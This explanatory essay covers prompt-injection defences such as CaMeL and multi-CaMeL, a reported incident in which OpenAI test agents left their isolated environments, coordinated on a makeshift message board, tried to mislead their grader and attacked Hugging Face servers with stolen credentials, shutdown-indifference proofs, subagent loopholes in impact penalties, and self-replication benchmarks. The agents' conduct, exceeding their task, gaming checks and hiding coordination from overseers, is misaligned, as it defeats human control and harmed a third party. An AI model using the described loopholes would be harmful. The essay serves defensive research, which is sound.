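CaMeL protects all five models very well. But with Haiku, it prevents roughly one successful attack per hundred attempts and causes thirty more ordinary tasks per hundred to fail, which is worthwhile only if a successful attack does far more harm than a failed task. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on the full benchmark, where none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but it solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

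Policies account for much of the loss, at least on some tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks with four recent models. Depending on the model, CaMeL solved 13 to 17 tasks without policies and 4 to 6 with them. So these models could write the programs, but the policies blocked much of the legitimate work. Chat tasks may suffer especially badly because they often involve sending one person what another wrote.

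Writing a program before seeing any data is also hard, even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues used none, and they had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the privileged model must write code to handle results it has never seen. CaMeL still lowered success by 21.6 points on average on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialist children answer questions about industrial equipment. The loss averaged 13.4 points with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models seem to cope better, so the loss may shrink as models improve. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that CaMeL is also much slower than a filter, since it may have to repair a faulty program and call the quarantined model several times.

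### False values that pass every check

CaMeL can't check whether a permitted value is correct. If the planted text changes the name of the document instead of Bob's address, the quarantined model may return the name of another file that Bob is allowed to read. The harness then sends Bob the wrong document, because both the recipient and the document are approved. *ROPE* (2026) calls this value manipulation. If the program's last step is to show the user a summary, the attacker can also influence its contents.

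Some apparent failures of this kind are harmless. In Ma and colleagues' tests, every attack that got past CaMeL was on a travel task. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a travel task run on a related system, TACIT, in which a planted review of one hotel recommended another. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

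A policy can also check the wrong thing. Singh and Srinivasa's coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and an injected instruction told it to include a secret. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. A filter that searched for the full line containing the secret in its source file stopped some uploads, but missed the secret when the agent left out the start of the line. CaMeL's record of permitted readers is better suited because it should follow a value even after a model rewrites or encodes it, though someone still has to set the permissions correctly.

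Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies, and that frequent approval requests may train people to click "yes" without reading. The tracking also has gaps. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL's harness can still treat a value as trusted even when untrusted text decided which branch of the program set it.

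### When one child's report becomes another's task

Running CaMeL inside every agent in a delegation tree isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator and two children, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. One child could read a database, and the other could send emails and chat messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants' details sent to Julie by chat, but the database contained an instruction to also email the details to an outside address.

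The database child's program returned the records without showing them to the child's privileged model. The orchestrator's program had a quarantined model summarise the records, then put the summary in the messaging child's task. Every child treats its task as the words of its user, so the messaging child's privileged model read the injected instruction as part of the request and wrote a program to send a chat message to Julie and an email to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

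They also prove that the problem applies to any tree of at least two agents in which some agent reads untrusted text. If that agent has a child, it can put what it read into the child's task. If it has a parent, it can report the text to the parent, which can put it into the next task it writes. The proof assumes only that users can make ordinary requests that pass one step's result to the next.

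The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every task into a message that the child's privileged model reads and a set of variables that the model can use by name but can't read. The harness rejects any message whose content depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator would write "send the summary to Julie" and pass the summary itself as a variable.

On the adapted AgentDojo tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent individually reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. Only about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded against individual CaMeL, and all of them had crossed between agents in this way. An attacker who knew about this weakness could target it, however. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point with the two strongest models.

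The separation conflicts with the usual advice to write specific briefs. Suppose one child traces a fault to the payments code. Under multi-CaMeL, the parent can't write "look in the payments code" in the next child's task, because the location came from a tool's output. The parent can pass the location as a variable, but the next child's privileged model has to plan the search without seeing the variable's contents.

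### Unexpected findings and fixed forms

A child that can return only fixed types also has trouble escalating problems. Suppose the program asks for Bob's address, but the meeting notes show that Bob has left the company and Carol now needs the document. The quarantined model can return Bob's old address or report that it couldn't find a suitable one, but it has no field for mentioning Carol. Letting it explain in its own words would solve the problem, but would also give an attacker somewhere to put an instruction.

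A parent can prepare for some problems in advance. In one multi-CaMeL run, Fable 5 had to find which of a cooling machine's sensors were relevant to overheating. Its program included a simpler question to ask a child if the first one returned an error, and the answer form had a yes-or-no field for whether there was enough information. An attacker might trigger the second question but couldn't add new ones. This works only for problems the parent expected when it wrote the program, and Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most failed tasks to plans that the agents couldn't revise after seeing the data.

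Some children on AssetOpsBench also hid the problem by returning data for similar machines or dates when they couldn't find data for the requested ones. The parent's program had no step to check for this, so it used the substitute data as if it were the requested data.

### Letting the child tell its parent more

Later designs loosen the restriction. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets a quarantined agent send its parent values of permitted data types, but no free text. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides untrusted results in variables but lets the planner inspect them through a model whose output the harness restricts to a fixed format. In the example about Bob, the planner could ask whether the notes name a different recipient, receive only "yes" or "no", and then change its plan. It would not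 find out about a different recipient without asking.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows much more. The parent lists the fields it wants before a child reads anything. The child fills them in, calling further tools if necessary, or returns one of several preset error messages. If a tool call would change anything outside the system, another model first compares it with the user's request and the list of earlier calls, without seeing the untrusted text. If that model rejects the call, the harness has a model remove anything resembling an instruction from the text, and the child tries again.

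With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, AgentSys solved 64.4% of ordinary tasks, an undefended agent 63.5% and CaMeL 30.0%. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time against AgentSys, 30.7% against the undefended agent and 0% against CaMeL. Much of AgentSys's protection came from keeping untrusted text out of the parent's context. Attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time with this separation but no checking or cleaning, and 8.62% with checking and cleaning but no separation.

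AgentSys can recover the warning about Carol because its fields can contain text. If the parent has included a field for anything unusual, the child can use it to explain that Bob has left. But an attacker can use the same field, and the harness checks the report's form but doesn't check its text for instructions. Security therefore depends partly on how the parent's model responds to that text, which CaMeL was meant to avoid.

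ROPE lets the agent read untrusted text but restricts what it can do afterwards. An action can use a sensitive value, such as a payment's recipient, only if that value can be traced to the user. A child could then describe a problem freely, and a hostile report could still distort the parent's answer but would be less likely to cause a harmful action. In Ma and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE solved 59.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 26.3% for CaMeL, but 4.4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded against ROPE and none succeeded against CaMeL. Several of these researchers also designed ROPE, and the tests used single agents, so its performance in a delegation tree is uncertain.

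Willison's original design also suggests a way for a child to escalate a problem without its parent reading the explanation. The controller can already show the user a variable that the privileged model can't see, so it could show the user the quarantined model's note about Carol, and the user could then make a new request. This would work best for rare problems, since frequent notes would bring back the user's habit of approving everything. An attacker may also have written the note, and Willison warns that such text could still trick a person into copying private data to an attacker's website.

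## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face: copies organising among themselves

CaMeL depends on a harness that controls what each agent can pass to the others. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another found a way to communicate. They divided up work, made rules for it and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports about 1,200 agents on a shared message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

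OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks, to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It meant each agent to work alone. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents broke out of their isolated environments and tried to mislead the program that graded them. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

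### From one request to a message board

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked other agents for ideas. It had noticed that they used the same internal store of software packages, so it left its message there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents mostly communicated as peers. By 13 July, they had posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,000 that asked questions or made requests. Fewer than 4,000 were mainly about coordination, such as making plans, claiming tasks or telling other agents to wait. These counts are approximate because the investigators sorted messages by the labels agents put at the start.

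### A coordinator that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent joined with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the board's main coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began assigning work to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active.

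Agents that took assignments from the coordinator often delegated further. In one project, the coordinator made several agents responsible for finding out how OpenAI scored the tasks. It told them to recruit agents that had little budget left and could run a risky experiment as they finished. One recruit received suggestions and program files from a dozen or more other agents, and its experiment revealed one detail of the scoring. The agents had formed a delegation tree two levels deep without a harness to create it.

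Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because it compares numbers from two different methods of identifying assignments.

Unlike a parent agent in a system designed for delegation, the coordinator couldn't start or stop other agents, and every agent it recruited already had a task from OpenAI. Its assignments were only text that other agents read and chose to act on. They worked like injected instructions, except that they came from a copy of the same model with a similar problem.

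The lead passed to other agents when the work changed. The agent that first managed to run code on Hugging Face's servers quickly became an important coordinator of the attack and assigned others to parts of it. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Most didn't need an order to join. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that only 25 gave an assignment or division of labour as one of their reasons.

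### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents developed a few words for managing shared work. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Agents used HOLD to tell others to wait, VETO or STOP to block an action, and GO to authorise one. These instructions weren't enforceable, but agents often complied.

In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared, and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to replace the file, because only the owner was supposed to change it. It looked at what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown to give the others time to veto the change, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent.

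The same rules sometimes had little effect. One agent proposed a riskier action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten shared code despite its HOLD, and suspected "someone reckless or malign". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent complaining that its team's work was blocked by another agent's programs, and that the other agent had "ignored our pause requests".

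Anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents adopted signatures and sent 429 signed messages that day. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

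A signature also can't show that the sender has any right to give the order. In Claude Code, the harness can distinguish a user's stop from a parent's. On the board, the agents could at best verify which agent had sent a message.

### Agents that gave up their own tasks

The group could learn something useful from some experiments that might crash the agent running them or ruin its task. One agent urged another to try such an experiment. The second agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

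Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the volunteer had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its "gut" was against going ahead but that fairness required it. The volunteer appears to have agreed, though the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

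The agent that had proposed the scoring experiments put its own task ahead of the group. It prepared an experiment of its own, then deleted it minutes before finishing because the risk to its task seemed too high for the likely benefit.

Much of this effort and sacrifice rested on a mistaken belief about grading. Agents had read in a paper about ExploitGym that a right answer wouldn't count unless they had reached it in the intended way. They repeated this to newcomers, and agents that already had answers kept working. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were reached, so these agents could have submitted theirs. Hundreds of copies agreed about the grader, but their agreement wasn't additional evidence because they all relied on the same source.

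### What the agents did not report

The investigators had a model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents followed through or looked for a way to report. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one reasoned. In another case, an agent saw a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but it sent the call to the message board.

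Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but this seldom changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. Another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a real person about access to a dataset. An agent, apparently the one that had found the stolen credentials, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The board could therefore restrain its members, but only when one of them objected.

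Wijk and colleagues infer that most agents joined the attack to learn about the grader. Of the 100 agents examined, 97 gave this as a reason, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have more than one reason. The investigators didn't closely check how these reasons were labelled, but they saw many agents share discoveries that couldn't help with their own tasks. They didn't notice any agents using the group's work while trying to avoid contributing.

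OpenAI's staff also failed to pass information upward. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to agents using such a board, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop the test. When the package store failed on 4 July, the leaders responsible for the response didn't understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next evening. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

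### Six days with the evidence

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. They couldn't run the internal model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases much of the rest. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they point out a redaction.

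Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them, often through large trees of subagents. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of what outsiders know about the attack's agents therefore comes from reports by delegated copies, including copies of a model that had taken part in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no specific case of an analyst lying, but they doubt they would have noticed one.

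The basic facts are better established than the agents' motives. The investigators had the messages themselves, and they could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their set of transcripts. Judgements about why an agent acted, or how well a group worked together, depended much more on the analysts' summaries.

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the dates and the questions, could redact the result and could refuse access next time. Some argued that nobody should call such an investigation independent. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computation from OpenAI. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI let them return twice, and before the last visit they had only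 about 285 transcripts.

Their answer is reasonable for the week they studied, but it doesn't cover what happened outside that week. In September 2026, an outside researcher reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the agents had broken in during this earlier attempt. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what its August report described.

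### Training to cooperate, or tasks with no solution

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when models applied their training in teamwork where they weren't supposed to. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company trained the internal model for persistence and "multiagent collaboration". Unauthorised communication also became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Part of the training took place while an earlier message board existed, so agents that used the board may have earned higher rewards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that training had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

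Another reading is that any capable agent will look for help if it can't solve its task, won't give up, and has a shared place to leave messages. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of them before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The first known request for help, in May, also came from an agent with an impossible task. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had forgotten to upload a file that one of these early tasks required. Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* quotes a stuck agent's hope that an agent in a "different environment" might supply what it needed.

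Impossible tasks explain very well why agents asked for help, but less well why others answered. Agents with similar problems could all gain from a shared solution, so some cooperation was in their own interest. But an agent about to finish gained nothing from an experiment whose result only later agents would see. Training to cooperate explains such help better, although it doesn't explain why so much of the discussion was about unsolved tasks.

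Both probably contributed, along with very large budgets that let some agents continue for days. A direct test would give the same impossible tasks and shared store to two versions of a model, only one of which had been trained to work in teams. The investigators couldn't run this test without access to the internal model, and their investigation didn't cover the causes in training. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one experimental model, but this doesn't help distinguish the two explanations without knowing how OpenAI trained Sol.

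How to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. If impossible tasks and a shared channel are enough to make copies organise, developers can remove broken tasks, let agents declare a task impossible and close the channels they know about. If cooperation training is a major cause, the models best suited to delegation will also be the most likely to use an ordinary shared folder to message each other.

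### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the internal model, delayed its largest training runs and began to isolate test environments more strictly. It is also using more computation to monitor agents' written reasoning. Monitoring could have caught this incident early, since agents wrote openly about the board and the attack. But staff had already linked an alert to the board in June and let the test continue, so alerts also have to reach someone with the authority and information to act.

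Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training environments will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This addresses a weakness OpenAI saw in the attack, when one agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's system seemed unauthorised and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The training has to be selective, because a child in a delegation tree must still accept its parent's task. It also leaves the model to decide which instructions to trust, whereas in a system like multi-CaMeL the harness controls which text can become an instruction. But a harness can only do this for the channels it covers, and OpenAI's agents had made their own.

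## The subagent problem: stopping copies and answering for them

A harness can stop any child it started, but not something an agent has set up elsewhere to continue the work, such as a program on another machine. This is part of what researchers call the subagent problem, in which an agent can respect every limit on its own behaviour and still create another agent that the limits don't cover. In this literature, a "subagent" is anything an agent builds to act for it, whether a second session of the same model or a robot.

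*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Any agents it builds must also be corrigible. The paper tries to specify a goal that would produce this behaviour, but proves that its main candidate fails the requirement about other agents.

### Indifference to the off switch

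In the paper's model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It always chooses the action with the highest expected score. One score, Uₙ, measures its ordinary work, and another, Uₛ, measures how well it shuts down. Suppose the agent receives Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. If shutting down scores less than working, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it scores more, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

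Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction, adapted from a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, so that the agent expects the same score either way. For a first action a, the score is

U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button,

U = Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does,

with f(a) = E[Uₙ | not pressed, a] − E[Uₛ | pressed, a],

where E means the expected value. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it scores highest by shutting down properly. Before that, it won't sacrifice any of its ordinary work just to make a press more or less likely.

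But the correction also removes any incentive for the agent to ensure that the things it builds will shut down. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent about to write the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey a shutdown command would lower the agent's score on its ordinary work by one point.

| Expected score | Machines that obey shutdown | Machines that ignore it |
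|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score, if somebody does | 50 | −1,000 |
| Correction f(a) | 49 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds machines that ignore the command because the correction term f(a) cancels the whole penalty. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since f(a) would grow by the same amount. The proof holds for any saving, however small.

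The formula also rewards the agent for having itself shut down after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, for an average of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The formula averages over only those cases, so the plan scores 10.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for building things without shutdown buttons would search for things that do the same job but fall outside the penalty's definition. Telling it to preserve shutdown above all else could make it use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can be stopped. They note that Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the machinery failure but makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

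A later variant, causal indifference, is meant to make an agent prepare for shutdown without trying to influence whether it happens. If the agent in the example gave shutdown a weight of 10% regardless of its actions, the obedient machines would be worth about 94 points and the other machines −10. But someone would still have to write a shutdown score that accounts for every kind of unstoppable creation.

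Today's language models don't maximise an explicit formula like this one, so the proof doesn't predict that they will write unstoppable software. But it shows that an agent willing to shut down won't necessarily build software that can be shut down. In an ordinary delegation tree, the harness has to guarantee that the copies can be stopped.

### A penalty that covers only one agent

Armstrong, who is also a co-author of *Corrigibility*, found a similar gap in impact penalties, which are supposed to keep an agent from gaining too much influence. One such penalty measures an agent's power by how well it could pursue various other goals if it tried. For an action a in situation s, it is

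penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could then achieve goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Armstrong's *Appendix*, a 2020 post on how a subagent could become powerful, describes a robot in a long corridor with teleporters along one side. Reaching a teleporter would let the robot go anywhere, so the penalty makes it stay two moves away from them as it walks to its goal. But the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby, and it incurs no penalty for this because it gets no closer to a teleporter. The first robot then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty, while the second walks straight to a teleporter.

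*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, another of Armstrong's posts from 2020, tests several repairs on a small grid. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the formula measures its power by how fast it could reach a red button. The robot starts eight moves from the red button and is penalized for moving closer. The short route to the blue button takes nine turns but passes near the red one, and the long route takes 28. A second robot can take the short route without any penalty, because the formula measures only the first robot's power. If building the second robot takes fewer than 19 turns, this is faster than the long route.

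The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, that ability would count as its own power. The penalty therefore rewards an agent for building something it can't command.

| What the penalty compares with | What it penalises | Effect of building a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| The situation if the agent had skipped its last action | Any change in the agent's power | The limit disappears |
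| The situation if the agent had never acted | Gaining power | The limit weakens |
| The situation if the agent had never acted | Losing power | The limit holds |

One repair is to look several turns ahead, assuming that the agent follows a set plan. But the agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's power as long as the agent follows that plan, and to do anything otherwise. The agent then departs from the plan by doing nothing, which frees the subagent. This trick fails if the plan is to do nothing, and the comparison then becomes much like the one with a world where the agent never acted. Even then, the limit weakens from "don't gain the power to press the red button" to "don't press it".

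Another fix would add the subagent's power to the penalty, but that requires a way to identify subagents. Armstrong points out that the agent could send a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose to turn, and a robot with a fixed program is not very different.

A reader suggested dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but said the agent might then try to stop people from becoming good at the measured goals, since the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Another reader disputed this and thought the change might be reasonable if the agent could see only part of the world. In a reply to *Appendix*, Alexander Turner, who had developed the penalty with colleagues, called the gap "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

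The penalty on losing power still works because an agent that gives its only legs to a subagent can no longer reach the red button itself. The agent avoids the penalty only if the subagent still obeys it. But Armstrong shows that an agent can sometimes escape a limit on gaining power without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past the red button without breaking the limit, because it can no longer reach the button, and a rule that covers only subagents would not prevent this.

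A limit on each instance may not limit the whole delegation tree. If a harness allows each instance 25 tool calls, a root that has used up its allowance can start a child with 25 more. A limit that counts calls across the whole tree prevents this.

### What keeps running when a parent stops

Suppose a user stops a root agent while one child is searching files, a command started by another child is copying a database, and a scheduled job is set to email customers at midnight. This ends only the root's session. The harness has to stop the searching child and the copying command separately, and someone has to cancel the email with whichever service holds the job. Stopping the agents won't recall an email that has already been sent.

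Stopping everything at once can also be a mistake. In the construction example, Soares and colleagues note that a crane that halts immediately might endanger people nearby. Taking down a half-finished building could require part of the agent to stay active for hours or days. So somebody has to decide in advance which actions should stop at once and which should first reach a safe point.

Ordinary software has a well-tested way to stop a program and everything it started on a single system. On Linux, a running program is a process, and processes can start others. When a parent process ends, its children normally keep running, and the system gives them a new parent. Service managers therefore keep all of a service's processes in one group and stop the group together.

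In Erlang, a programming language designed for telephone exchanges, processes called supervisors start and monitor workers. To shut down, a supervisor stops its workers in reverse order of starting. By default, it gives each worker five seconds to clean up before ending it by force. A supervisor also limits how often it restarts crashed workers. With the standard settings, a second crash within five seconds makes it stop all its workers and itself. The supervisor above it then has to deal with the failure, so escalation doesn't depend on the worker's judgement.

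The same design suits a delegation tree, with the harness as supervisor. The harness should first block new children, so that a running child can't replace one that has just stopped. It can then end the sessions and the commands they started, and list any jobs on other services. However, a supervisor can track only work that started through it. Even in Claude Code, a command can outlast the turn of the child that started it, and a job on an outside service is harder still to track.

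### Runaway trees and the limits that catch them

Early versions of Anthropic's Research feature started far too many subagents, and Cursor's engineers had to stop one runaway swarm of agents by hand. In both cases, the reported problem was wasted work.

Anthropic responded with written rules, but a harness can enforce a number, and which number it enforces makes a big difference:

- A limit on active children, such as OpenAI's default, slows a tree down but doesn't limit its total size.
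- A limit on depth doesn't restrict how many children each instance starts.
- A shared budget limits the total. If a tree has $50 and each child costs at least ten cents, it can never have more than 500 children.

A budget works best if each child's allowance comes out of its parent's, as in Christiano's meta-execution. But the budget can run out halfway through an important change, so the harness still needs a safe way to stop.

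*Overlaying Governance* (2026) limits how far permission can be passed down, rather than how many levels of agents can run. A person can let an agent pass on some of its authority, but only through a chain of fixed length. A child beyond that length could still run, but the systems it tried to use would refuse its requests. The paper also describes permission that applies only under certain conditions, such as in one region, and permission that several people must approve. It focuses on access to resources because restricting everything an agent might do is much harder.

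### Copies outside the operator's control

None of these limits applies to a model that has copied its weights to a machine outside its operator's control. RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills a model would need to do this and keep the copy running, including obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the weights and starting the copy. With ten attempts per task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

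The institute has since reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. That is a fast improvement, but success on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing the whole process. If a model had to pass four independent stages and had a 60% chance of passing each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

*SOCK* (2025) sets a stricter standard. A model has to create a working copy of itself, and the copying has to persist and work in different computing environments. The benchmark revealed significant obstacles, including models' difficulty retaining context and making decisions with several agents.

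*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable machine on a network and start a working copy of a model there, together with its harness and instructions. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 6–19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they were copying Qwen's weights, not their own. The older Opus 4 succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5 in none. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the current figures may well be higher.

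Air and colleagues report that a successful copy can repeat the process on a new machine. But Opus copied Qwen rather than itself, so the copies it left would presumably succeed at Qwen's rate, not Opus's 81%.

If each copy tries k new machines and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves pk successors on average, and the number of copies tends to grow only if pk is above 1. With p = 0.33, three attempts give 0.99 successors and four give 1.32. At 1.32, each new generation is larger than the last, and after ten generations the newest would be about sixteen times the original size. This assumes that the copies keep finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough. Qwen3.6-27B reached its 33% on a single A100, an expensive data-centre processor that most computers don't have. The results show that the sequence is possible under test conditions, but not how far it would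 spread on the internet.

A model normally can't read its own weights, so a company can prevent direct copying by keeping them secure. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) studies another route, in which a model writes the code and training material for an offspring. Its first experiments use models with 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, and the offspring learns only to repeat the process. To match its parent, an offspring would have to learn everything the parent knows, and training models on their own output can make them worse.

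### Permissions that shrink and expire

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, includes a rule called privilege attenuation, under which an agent can pass on only those of its permissions that the subtask requires. Suppose a root agent can read and change a project folder and send email. It gives a child permission to read the folder, and the child gives its own child permission to read one file. If that last child obeys an injected instruction, it still can't send email or change anything.

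They suggest enforcing this with tokens, digital passes that list what the holder may do. Each agent can add restrictions before passing a token on. Another rule could limit which permissions an agent may give to others, since an agent that uses a tool competently may still be a poor judge of who else should have it. A monitoring system that detects suspicious behaviour would cancel the tokens throughout the chain.

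An expiry time ends a permission even if everyone has forgotten the orphan that holds it, whereas cancellation requires someone to notice the problem. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission ends automatically. If permissions last an hour and somebody stops the parent at a random moment, an orphan keeps its access for another half hour on average and an hour at most. Shorter permissions reduce this time but interrupt long tasks more often for renewal.

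Narrow permissions also don't prevent leaks between children, such as the one Peters-Gill and colleagues found when one child's report became part of another's task.

According to Tomašev and colleagues, widely used standards lack many of these features. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, gives a caller either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to grant read-only access to part of the tool. A2A, a protocol for tasks between agents, accepts a task marked "completed" without further checks.

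### Who is responsible for a child's work

A reader of Armstrong's gridworld post asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and noted that the answer depends on Carl's age, among other things. Turner replied that responsibility is a distraction when measuring impact. The question of responsibility is harder to avoid when an AI system delegates a task to a copy of itself and the copy deletes a customer's records.

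Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the chain of agreements. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, then B answers to A for C's mistakes and can seek compensation from C. A can't usually watch C directly, so B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement, for example that C completed the subtask with a quality score of 0.87. A then has to judge how well B checks C's work.

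The signature proves that B made the statement, but not that B read the material. Under the proposal, agents therefore delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and keep dividing a task until each part meets that condition. This is sensible for code with good tests, but Christiano's work gives reason to doubt that every task can be divided this way.

For long chains, the proposal includes "liability firebreaks", set points at which an agent must either accept responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. But an instance of a language model has no money and may no longer exist when the damage becomes apparent, so in practice accepting responsibility means that a company or a person has agreed to pay. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* ties every agent more directly to an accountable human owner.

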